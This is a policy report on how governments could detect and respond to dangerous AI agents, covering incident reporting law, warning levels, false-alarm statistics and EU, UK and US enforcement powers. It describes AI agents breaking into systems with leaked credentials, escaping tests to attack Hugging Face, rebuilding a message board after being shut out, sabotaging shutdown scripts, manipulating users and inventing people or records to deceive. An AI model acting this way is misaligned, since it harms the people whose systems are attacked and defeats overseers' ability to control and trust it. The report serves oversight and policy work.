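Suppose an AI developer asks an agent to compare the prices of medical tests. The agent finds a working password in a public code repository and uses it to log in to the ordering system of a company that processes blood tests for hospitals in London and Lyon. It reads a list of file names but sees no patient data, copies nothing and leaves. The hospitals notice nothing.

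Nobody authorised the login, and an agent that can read the ordering system might also be able to cancel orders. For early warning, this is exactly the kind of event a government would want to know about. The rules would probably apply as follows:

| Rule | Report required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No serious harm, and an agent that compares prices is unlikely to count as high-risk |
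| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Probably not | No serious harm; the Code of Practice mentions cyberattacks, so a company that signed it might still have to report |
| California and New York | No | No injury or catastrophe, and no sign that the agent deceived its developer |
| EU cyber security law (NIS2) | Possibly, by the supplier | Only if the law covers the supplier and the login could have caused severe disruption |
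| Current UK cyber security rules | No | No actual effect on an essential service |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Probably, by the supplier | Only if a regulator has designated it a critical supplier and the login could have had an adverse effect |

The British designation is plausible. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the government cites providers of diagnostics to the National Health Service as an example of critical suppliers.

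Other laws would apply if the story were slightly different. If the agent had opened patients' records, the supplier might have had to tell a data protection authority within 72 hours. If it had broken in through a flaw in commercial software, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act might have applied to the software's manufacturer. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* explains that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning of actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. The Act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and it isn't obvious that an agent looking for prices is one.

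In the original story, the developer has no clear duty to report, although only it could explain why the agent logged in. The supplier may have a duty, but it knows only that somebody used a valid password. Its report would probably describe an ordinary case of password theft, and the regulator would have no reason to ask whether the same agent had accessed other suppliers' systems. If both had to report, the NCSC could match the two reports by time and place.

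### Records built from the news

When no law requires a report, the public record depends largely on journalists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which builds its records automatically from news articles. Software collects articles about AI from a large number of news sites and groups those about the same event. A language model then decides which of these descriptions fits:

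- an incident, in which an AI system led to harm
- a hazard, in which it could plausibly have done so
- complementary information about AI incidents or hazards, such as a new policy
- something unrelated

The model also writes a short summary, explains its decision and adds labels for the industry, the people affected and the type of harm. This makes the OECD monitor cheap and international, and it needs no cooperation from AI companies. But its record of the Loss of Control Observatory's July figures treats more than 300 incidents as one, and labels the systems involved as chatbots and content generators, so somebody searching for agents by label could miss it. The explanation in the record also lists injuries to people through cyberattacks, although most of the Observatory's cases did little harm. Each record carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

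Better software could correct these errors, but it couldn't find events that nobody has written about. A monitor based on news would have missed the Medicare breach for about three months. The hazards category can include near misses in principle, but a journalist first has to hear about them, and the agent in the hospital supplier's system would be unlikely to make the news. The monitor's totals also rise when newspapers become more interested in AI. The monitor is therefore more useful for collecting examples from many countries than for measuring whether agents are becoming more dangerous.

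### Protection for those who report

A company that reports a near miss gives its regulator, its customers and perhaps a court evidence of its own mistakes. If it says nothing, there is a good chance nobody will find out. The EU's NIS2 cyber security law reduces this deterrent to reporting. Notifying the authorities doesn't in itself increase an organisation's liability, and voluntarily reporting a near miss doesn't impose extra obligations on it.

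Cyber security also has a long-established way of sharing lessons without helping attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to prepare a fix. The flaw then gets a public reference number, which lets any organisation check whether it uses the affected software. AI developers could share patterns of agent behaviour in much the same way. A short anonymous notice about the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in late May could have prompted other developers to check their own package services in June.

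Aviation's reporting methods don't transfer perfectly to AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a pilot's name from a report hides their identity fairly well. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so readers could often guess which one a report was about. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to want dangers fixed, because they are on board the plane. A large company might instead treat reporting incidents quickly as an easy way to avoid penalties for carelessness.

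Protecting employees more fully than companies would therefore make sense. A regulator could promise not to fine a company for a near miss that it reports promptly, but still punish it for concealing events or ignoring a problem it had already reported. California's law already bans developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But it mainly protects staff who work on critical safety incidents and who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. An engineer who noticed an agent reading a hospital supplier's file names might not be protected.

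## Deciding when signals justify a warning

A government that receives incident reports, test results and complaints about agents behaving strangely has to decide which deserve a warning. People stop listening if it warns about everything, but the harm may already have happened by the time it is certain. Intelligence agencies have worked on this problem since the early Cold War, and their method, called indications and warning, suits AI agents reasonably well.

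### How indications and warning works

US agencies developed the method after the Second World War to anticipate events such as missile launches and military build-ups. It has four steps, shown here with an invented example from banking:

1. **Name the harm.** AI agents at many banks send wrong payments on the same day.
2. **List the indicators**, the observable signs that would make this harm more likely. One might be that agents at two unrelated banks make the same unauthorised payment within 24 hours.
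3. **Look for evidence of each indicator.** The banking supervisor compares the banks' records every day.
4. **Tie levels of concern to responses.** After one match, the supervisor calls both banks and the model's developer. After five, it asks every bank that uses the model to have a person approve large payments.

It is important to list the warning signs before any evidence arrives, because each sign is easy to explain away on its own before a disaster, and almost any detail can look like a warning afterwards. A list also tells analysts what to look for. If they haven't seen a sign that they would expect to see before a harm, that harm is less likely.

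Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), of the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, adapted the method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They drew on interviews, two crisis exercises and four closed discussions with developers and researchers. They call a possible sign an indicator and documented evidence of it an indication. For example, "an AI system resists being switched off" is an indicator, and an experiment in which a system does so is an indication.

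### The seven indicators

| Indicator | Meaning | Example in the February 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions | Models acted covertly more often when they did not think they were in a test |
| Manipulation | Exploiting susceptible people, or working with other AI systems to get around controls | Models learnt to target the 2% of users who were easy to manipulate, and behaved well with the rest |
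| Deception | Creating false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | A coding agent deleted a database, then invented over 4,000 user records to hide this |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, data or human help beyond set limits | None listed under this heading |
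| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | A game-playing agent ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and ignored a coin placed elsewhere |
| Drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour during use | User ratings can reward persuasive answers over truthful ones |

Most of this evidence comes from experiments. The indicators also overlap, which matters because the framework sets its warning levels partly by counting them. For example, an agent that lies to avoid being switched off shows deception and self-preservation, and perhaps scheming too.

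### The warning levels and the summer of 2026

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with consistent patterns; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or signs that the behaviour is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
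| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or autonomous operation that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; and/or an AI system successfully pursuing its own goals, with effects cascading across connected systems |

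In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three sets of incidents at level 2:

- **The attack on Hugging Face** showed unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation.
- **The breaches by Anthropic's models** at three organisations showed unauthorised resource acquisition.
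- **A test by AISI** in the UK showed unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

The think tank chose level 2 because the incidents had reached production systems and all showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition, but its own analysis supports level 3. One criterion for level 3 is two or more indicators in the same system or context, and the think tank found two in the Hugging Face case and three in AISI's. There were also signs of growing capability, since OpenAI had reported that earlier models gave up when they met the same obstacle in the sandbox.

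One could even argue for level 4. AISI's incident had three indicators, and the invented people were a form of concealment. OpenAI's agents also rebuilt their message board after staff had shut them out, which arguably undermined a safety mechanism. However, the incidents were clearly not widespread in early August, and the wording leaves unclear whether a case must meet all of the first four criteria or only one.

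The deleted database is a good reason not to set the warning level by a single criterion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found deception, self-preservation and scheming in that case, so counting indicators alone would have rated it level 4, or "severe", in 2025. If one company's deleted database is rated "severe", the scale has little room to rank worse incidents above it. Level 3 therefore fits the summer of 2026 best.

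The think tank counted the incidents as production incidents because they affected real systems, which is the better reading for a government. A sceptic could still argue for level 1, because most of the agents were in evaluations and none was working for customers. If the same evidence can support any level from 1 to 4, the criteria need tighter wording.

The framework also leaves out most of the fourth step. It is meant to help governments and companies agree on responses in advance, but it does not list any, so a move from level 2 to level 3 would not oblige anyone to act.

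### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a government monitors for a precursor, an early sign that sometimes comes before serious harm, such as agents leaving each other unauthorised messages. The precursor is present in 0.5% of weeks. The monitor catches 90% of these weeks and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones for AI agents.

In 10,000 weeks, the precursor is present in 50, and the monitor catches 45 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 2% of the other 9,950 weeks, which makes 199. Only 45 of its 244 alarms are right, or about 18%. The general formula is:

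share of alarms that are right = bc ÷ [bc + (1 − b)f]

Here b is the share of weeks with the precursor, c is the share of those weeks that the monitor correctly flags, and f is the share of other weeks that it wrongly flags. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because weeks without the precursor are so much more common.

| Monitor | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| As described | 18% |
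| Catches every precursor | 20% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.2% of other weeks | 69% |
| As described, but the precursor is present in 5% of weeks | 70% |

When a precursor is rare, it helps much more to reduce false alarms than to catch the last few real cases.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. This one raises the chance that the precursor is present from 0.5% to 18%, while a week without an alarm lowers it to about 0.05%. A single monitor would raise only about one false alarm a year, which is manageable. A government that ran 100 of them would get more than 100 a year and would need staff to check them.

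A second monitor helps even more. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, the precursor is present in 91% of the weeks when both raise an alarm. But requiring both alarms would miss 19% of precursors, instead of the 10% that one monitor misses. The second monitor adds little if it uses the same data as the first, as when two news reports are based on the same company statement.

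### When to act on a doubtful alarm

An alarm that is right 18% of the time may still justify action. If the action would fully prevent the loss, it is worth taking when:

cost of acting < probability of the loss × size of the loss

Suppose the precursor always leads to a $100 million loss unless somebody acts. After an alarm, it is worth spending up to about $18 million to prevent that loss. This limit already accounts for the money the government would spend responding to false alarms. If only one precursor in ten leads to the loss, the limit falls to about $1.8 million.

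Many actions prevent only part of the loss. Switching off one agent, for example, may leave its copies running. The right-hand side then has to be multiplied by the share of the loss that the action prevents, so an action that prevents half of the $100 million loss is worth at most about $9 million. Any harm the action causes, such as delayed treatment when a hospital loses its scheduling agents, counts as part of its cost.

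Officials can also investigate before they decide. Assume that pausing the agents at once would prevent the whole $100 million loss, but that pausing them after two days would prevent only half. If the investigation costs almost nothing and settles whether the alarm is right, the best choice depends on the cost of the pause:

- **Below about $11 million**, pause at once.
- **Between $11 million and $50 million**, investigate first and pause only if the alarm is right.
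- **Above $50 million**, do not pause, because by then the pause would cost more than it saved.

The faster harm grows, the less of it a later pause can prevent, and the stronger the case for acting before the facts are clear. The case is also stronger when an action has few drawbacks and is easy to reverse. For example, stopping OpenAI's evaluation on 27 June would probably have had few drawbacks, even if it might not have prevented the attack.

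This rule is less reliable for extreme losses. A government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster from which a country could not recover. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. Such a risk is a good reason to prepare, but it does not justify an expensive measure that is unlikely to work.

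A developer will tend to pause its agents later than society would want, because much of the loss they could cause would fall on others. Somebody outside the company should therefore also have a say in when to pause them.

### Who can turn a signal into a decision

In the EU, a scientific panel can formally require the authorities to look at a signal. ERA Portal Austria reports in *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) that the panel has 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 90*, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the facts and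 the panel's reasons.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, either by beginning formal measures or by closing the alert, according to the European Commission's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). The rule is useful because officials cannot leave an awkward warning unanswered.

Two weeks is quick enough for a pattern that builds up slowly. About six weeks passed between when OpenAI's staff first saw the agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was over within days, so an alert sent after it began would have come too late. The panel also has to learn about a problem before it can send an alert, and in June hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known. Because alerts concern models, they would not easily cover a flaw in a tool that many models share.

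The panel is still new and met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, as saying that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "has been silence". The alert procedure and the Commission's full enforcement powers began only after the attack, which explains why the Commission took no formal action but not why it gave no public assessment.

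Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, has proposed a federal council on AI risks that would meet every week. Her Oman Observer article, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), describes a council of technical leaders from AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials, who would discuss incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models. They would then write a classified assessment of the most plausible dangers, covering the evidence for and against each, the gaps in what they know and the steps to take.

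The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly bases the idea on a CISA programme in which competing companies shared information about cyber threats. She says that programme lacked a regular schedule and a link to decisions.

Her strongest point is that one named person would have to decide. Her historical argument is weaker because she cites warnings that came before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Fukushima nuclear accident, but leaves out similar warnings that no disaster followed. A council that asks every week for the most dangerous plausible explanation will get 52 a year, most of them wrong, so it would need to record how earlier assessments turned out. Companies would also help judge their own products, but without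 them the council would lack much of the evidence.

An earlier proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more conventional. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends a working group of government agencies on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House's science office and the National Security Council. It also recommends contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, so that officials can act quickly when one occurs. Such plans would provide the link between levels and responses that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues left open, and Easterly's council could decide when to use them.

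### What 24 countries have in place

The most detailed comparison of national preparations is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers looked for public evidence in 24 countries up to 31 August 2026 and gave each country one of five grades on each of 22 topics. The top two grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

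| Topic | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risk signals | 16 of 24 |
| Incident response, recovery and review | around 40% |
| Permissions, responsibility and traceability for AI agents | around one-third |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Registration of AI systems, auditing and detection of anomalies | 6 of 24 |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
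| Limits on permissions and control of deployment | 5 of 24 |

Many more countries monitor AI risks in general than can collect reports of particular incidents or restrict a system. Countries that can't collect such reports may therefore learn that agents are becoming more dangerous without learning which agent caused a recent incident.

Even the figure of 16 is generous, because no country had to show that its monitoring had found anything in time. To get the second-highest grade for monitoring, a country needs an official body responsible for it and a risk report, plus either regular publication or a single public warning since 2024. Similarly, a country can get the second-highest grade for registration and anomaly detection with a searchable public register and some audits, even if it has never detected an anomaly.

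The comparison may also be too harsh in places. It counts only public evidence specific to AI, so it misses classified intelligence work and general cyber defences that would also catch a misbehaving agent. The World Internet Conference warns that finding no evidence does not prove that a country has no arrangements, and it does not rank the countries. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the world.

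### Whether laboratory signs predict real harm

A model that sabotaged a shutdown script in an experiment may never do so in ordinary use. Sabotage in that experiment became less common when the researchers told the models more clearly that shutdown took priority. Nobody has yet measured how often any of the seven indicators comes before real harm.

Evidence from the summer of 2026 gives this objection some support. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described 11 kinds of case, most of them from experiments. They linked four to self-preservation and none to unauthorised resource acquisition. In August, the think tank found unauthorised resource acquisition in all three sets of incidents and self-preservation in none. Three sets are too few to settle the matter, and agents in hacking tests are especially likely to gain access they shouldn't have. Still, the behaviour most prominent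 in experiments may not be the first to cause trouble outside them.

Experiments can show what AI agents can do. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model claimed to have a vision impairment so that a person would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Three years later, an agent in an AISI test invented whole identities to deceive a software maintainer. A government could use laboratory results to decide what to monitor, and wait for evidence from deployed systems before taking expensive action.

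The seven indicators mostly describe what a single AI system does, which is a bigger gap for detecting society-wide harm. A government would also need indicators of spread, such as the same unauthorised action at several organisations on one day, a sudden rise in messages between agents that should work alone, or the same stolen credentials appearing in different sectors. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that future failures may take unforeseen forms, so any list will need regular additions.

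### Ignored alarms and moved thresholds

If four alarms in five are false, the people who receive them will soon pay less attention. One remedy is to keep the first response small. Frequent false alarms do little damage if each leads to an hour of checking, but a lot if each shuts down a payment system. Telling people how each alarm turned out also helps, because they lose trust faster when the operators of a warning system never admit mistakes.

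People can stop paying attention to a warning level even if there are no false alarms. If the world stays at level 2 for years, the number will stop meaning anything to them. Separate levels for sectors such as health care and finance would change more often and give each recipient more information.

Agreed thresholds are also easy to ignore once they are reached. The downsides of acting are immediate and certain, while the harm is only possible, so there is always a reason to wait for more evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that by level 4, dangerous systems may already be widely used, and people may have too little time to contain them. The most important responses therefore have to begin at level 2 or 3, when they are hardest to defend in public.

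Officials may instead change the threshold, and sometimes they should, because nobody could set it well at the first attempt. A change made during an incident is more suspicious, especially if it avoids an expensive response. A government could allow changes only at fixed reviews and require a published reason for each one. During an incident, the official in charge could still decide not to act, but would have to sign a record of which threshold had been reached and why they did not act.

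## Legal powers and other means of acting early

A government that decides to act on a warning about AI agents has options ranging from non-binding advice to taking a model off the market. The table lists the main options from weakest to strongest, and how far governments had used them on AI by early December 2026.

| Means | Who holds it | Trigger | Speed | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Cyber agencies, regulators | None needed | Months to write | Often, including on agents |
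| Conditions on purchase or use | Public buyers, lawmakers | A new contract or law | On signature for a contract, years for a law | The EU's duty to suspend risky systems has not yet begun |
| Stress tests and audits | Financial supervisors, outside auditors | A supervisor's decision or a company's promise | Months | A British parliamentary committee has asked for AI stress tests |
| Orders for information | European Commission, US Federal Trade Commission, others | Doubts about compliance | Weeks to months | In the EU since 29 August |
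| Restrictions on a model or service | European Commission, data protection authorities | A suspected breach or serious risk | Possibly days in urgent cases | Italy in 2023; none under the EU's rules for general-purpose models |
| Fines | Mostly the same bodies, and courts | A breach | Months or years | None under those EU rules |

### Guidance and the costs it leaves out

In May 2026, the Five Eyes cyber agencies advised organisations never to give an AI agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their joint guidance, also published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security as *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), recommends considering alternatives to using an agent, such as dropping a low-value task.

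Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January. It is more concerned with management and asks organisations to:

- choose suitable tasks and limit each agent's tools and data in advance
- decide who answers for an agent and which actions need a person's approval
- test agents, introduce them gradually and monitor them
- explain to users what an agent can do, and train them to use it

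Both documents are voluntary. They are useful to an organisation that wants to protect itself, but much less useful when the harm falls on others. Suppose a delivery company could spend $1 million a year on having people approve its agents' riskier actions, which would prevent expected annual losses of $400,000 for the company and $5 million for everyone else. Society would gain $4.4 million a year overall, but the company would lose $600,000. Guidance can make the company's manager aware of the $5 million in losses to others, but the company still wouldn't bear them.

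Victims often can't protect themselves by following the guidance either. Hugging Face could have managed its own agents perfectly and still been attacked in July, because the agents that attacked it belonged to OpenAI.

Guidance can weaken a stricter law. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, point out that data protection law and British financial rules require companies to achieve certain outcomes. In theory, a company that fails to achieve them is in breach whatever the reason. In practice, regulators often indicate that a company that followed their guidance will only have to fix the problem. This is fair to careful companies, but it doesn't help a customer who has already lost money. Monitoring can also produce evidence against the company that does it, so some may prefer not to know what their agents are doing.

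### Conditions on purchase and use

A government can set stricter terms for the AI agents it buys. A health ministry could refuse to buy a scheduling agent unless the supplier kept logs, reported unauthorised actions within two days and let hospitals switch the agent off. This needs no new law, but it doesn't affect developers that sell nothing to the government, or tests run before there is a product to sell.

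Lawmakers can set conditions for private users too. Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it may present a risk. Reed and colleagues consider this duty absolute, whereas most of the Act's other duties for users only require reasonable care. This rule suits early action because a hospital, for example, wouldn't have to wait for a regulator or for proof of harm. However, the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and many ordinary office agents will probably never fall under them.

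### Trading halts after the flash crash

Finance has the most experience of stopping automated systems before anyone understands what has gone wrong. After the flash crash of May 2010, US regulators and exchanges adopted three kinds of safeguard:

- **Limits for single shares.** From June 2010, exchanges paused certain shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013, they began to replace this with price bands around the average of the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies' shares. Trades cannot take place outside the band, and if the price stays stuck at its edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.
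- **Limits for the whole market.** Since 2013, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. A fall of 13% does the same, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.
- **Checks on orders.** Brokers must have controls that block faulty or excessive orders before they reach an exchange.

Exchanges used the market-wide halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the market never reached the 13% limit. The limits for single shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times. Many halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund while some of its shares were not trading.

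China's experience was worse, and it shows that a badly chosen threshold can speed up the harm it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when the market fell 5% and a halt for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The limits were so close together that, after the first halt, investors had a reason to sell before the second. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the system.

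Trading halts based on prices can also fail to stop a faulty program. On 1 August 2012, trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Most of the affected shares stayed within the price limits then in force. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million because its checks on orders were inadequate.

AI agents outside finance have no equivalent of a share price that everybody can watch, and their actions don't all pass through a single exchange. The closest match is probably a payment network, which could automatically hold agents' payments if their number jumped far above normal. The network would have to set the limit carefully, since many legitimate payments also arrive together, such as wages at the end of the month. But it could agree on the rule in advance, so nobody would have to debate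 whether to hold payments while the money was being sent.

### Stress tests for AI

A stress test shows how banks would cope with an imagined shock. In a 2026 report, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests by the end of the year. According to Reed and colleagues, existing financial safeguards focus on human failures, not on failures that arise when agents interact.

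An AI stress test could work like this:

1. The supervisor chooses a scenario, such as a false news report that a popular model accepts as true.
2. Each bank runs its agents in a simulation with their real permissions and reports what they do.
3. The supervisor adds up the results and checks whether the market could absorb them.
4. Banks change their agents' limits, and the supervisor repeats the test.

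The third step is the most important. Suppose 25 banks use the same model, and each bank's agents respond by selling $200 million of bonds within an hour. The sales total $5 billion, and if buyers can absorb only $2 billion an hour, prices will collapse. A bank that tested only its own agents would miss the problem, because no single bank's sale looks dangerous. Requiring the agents to spread their sales over four hours would reduce the total to $1.25 billion an hour.

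The committee can make recommendations to the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, but can't give them orders. In July, Reed and colleagues described the tests only as a recommendation and mentioned none that had taken place. They also expected Britain to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Financial regulators would then have some direct authority over companies that many banks depend on, but not over those companies' work for other customers.

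### The EU's ladder of powers

The European Commission has the most detailed legal powers over advanced AI models. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities are responsible for most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The office gained 38 staff to monitor companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. It can take four main steps:

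1. **Request information.** The Commission may ask for a provider's documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the provider must answer, under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 91*.
2. **Test the model.** The AI Office may do this if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* shows that it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
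3. **Request changes.** The Commission may ask a provider to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make its promises binding, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.
4. **Impose a fine.** For a large company, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The provider must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, as the European Commission's *Article 101* sets out.

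A provider that ignores a "request" to withdraw a model risks a fine. The maximum for a company with annual sales of €20 billion would be €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows the European Commission to order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the provider has broken the law. The regulation sets no minimum waiting period for this, so the Commission could probably act within days. By contrast, a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

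The same rules let the Commission's testers ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on. They can demand all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. They may also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. This stops the company from preparing its model for the test, but it also removes a record that would be valuable if an agent escaped during one, so the Commission should keep its own log.

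CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, called for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models' security when it commented on a draft of the regulation. The security concern is serious because each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. The final text requires outside experts to follow security protocols. A provider might also argue in court that the power to ban a model goes beyond the "detailed arrangements" for proceedings that the AI Act asked the Commission to write.

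Models already on the market before August 2025 face enforcement only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### Questions but no sanctions

By early December 2026, the Commission had used only the first of these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests for information to 29 August. One set concerned safety and went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including some from China, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The other concerned copyright.

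OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 November, it sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been over the summer, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
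| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 29 August | First requests for information |
| 6 November | Specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies |
| December, or January 2027 | Planned start of formal proceedings |

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* gives the date of the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports the plan for formal proceedings, citing unnamed sources. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

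Almost four months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the Commission's specific questions. The Commission lacked enforcement powers for the first three weeks, which explains only a small part of the delay. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still had no overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Even if the Commission legally orders a company to hand over its records, it can't obtain information that the company doesn't have.

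The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This would make it less dependent on companies' answers.

### Whether the AI Act covers a laboratory accident

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the two companies' cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited in the article said this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

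One reply is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But lawmakers presumably had planned trials in mind, and neither company meant its agents to attack anyone. The better reply is that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from use. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems stronger for a model the company already sells than for one it never releases.

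Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest power, ordering a model kept off the European market, would not stop a company from running it on its own computers in California. Binding commitments about how a company isolates and monitors its agents would be more useful against accidents during testing than a ban on sales.

### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

Britain has no comparable set of powers over AI developers. The government tests models by agreement, and existing regulators deal with harm in their own fields. One of them, the Information Commissioner's Office, took action in 2022 against Clearview AI, an American company whose software had collected billions of images of faces from the internet. French, Italian and Greek authorities did the same, and Reed and colleagues report that the authorities held the company responsible even though its software worked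 autonomously. Those powers apply only to the misuse of personal data, so they would be of little help against agents that broke into a power company.

Data protection authorities can act quickly, as Italy's did against ChatGPT under a law that predated the service. On 30 March 2023, it temporarily prohibited ChatGPT from using Italians' personal data because it saw no legal basis for that use. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls. This is probably the clearest European case of a regulator interrupting a major AI service.

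The US federal government relies more on voluntary commitments. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls and outside auditors. Courts cannot enforce the accord, so its value depends on whether the companies choose independent auditors and publish the auditors' findings.

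The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can demand documents from companies and take them to court over unfair or deceptive practices, such as false claims about an AI developer's safety controls. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating AI developers. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It first obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it, which makes it a slow means of stopping an agent.

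American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent auditor to approve a model. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may lead to stricter obligations, but court cases can take years.

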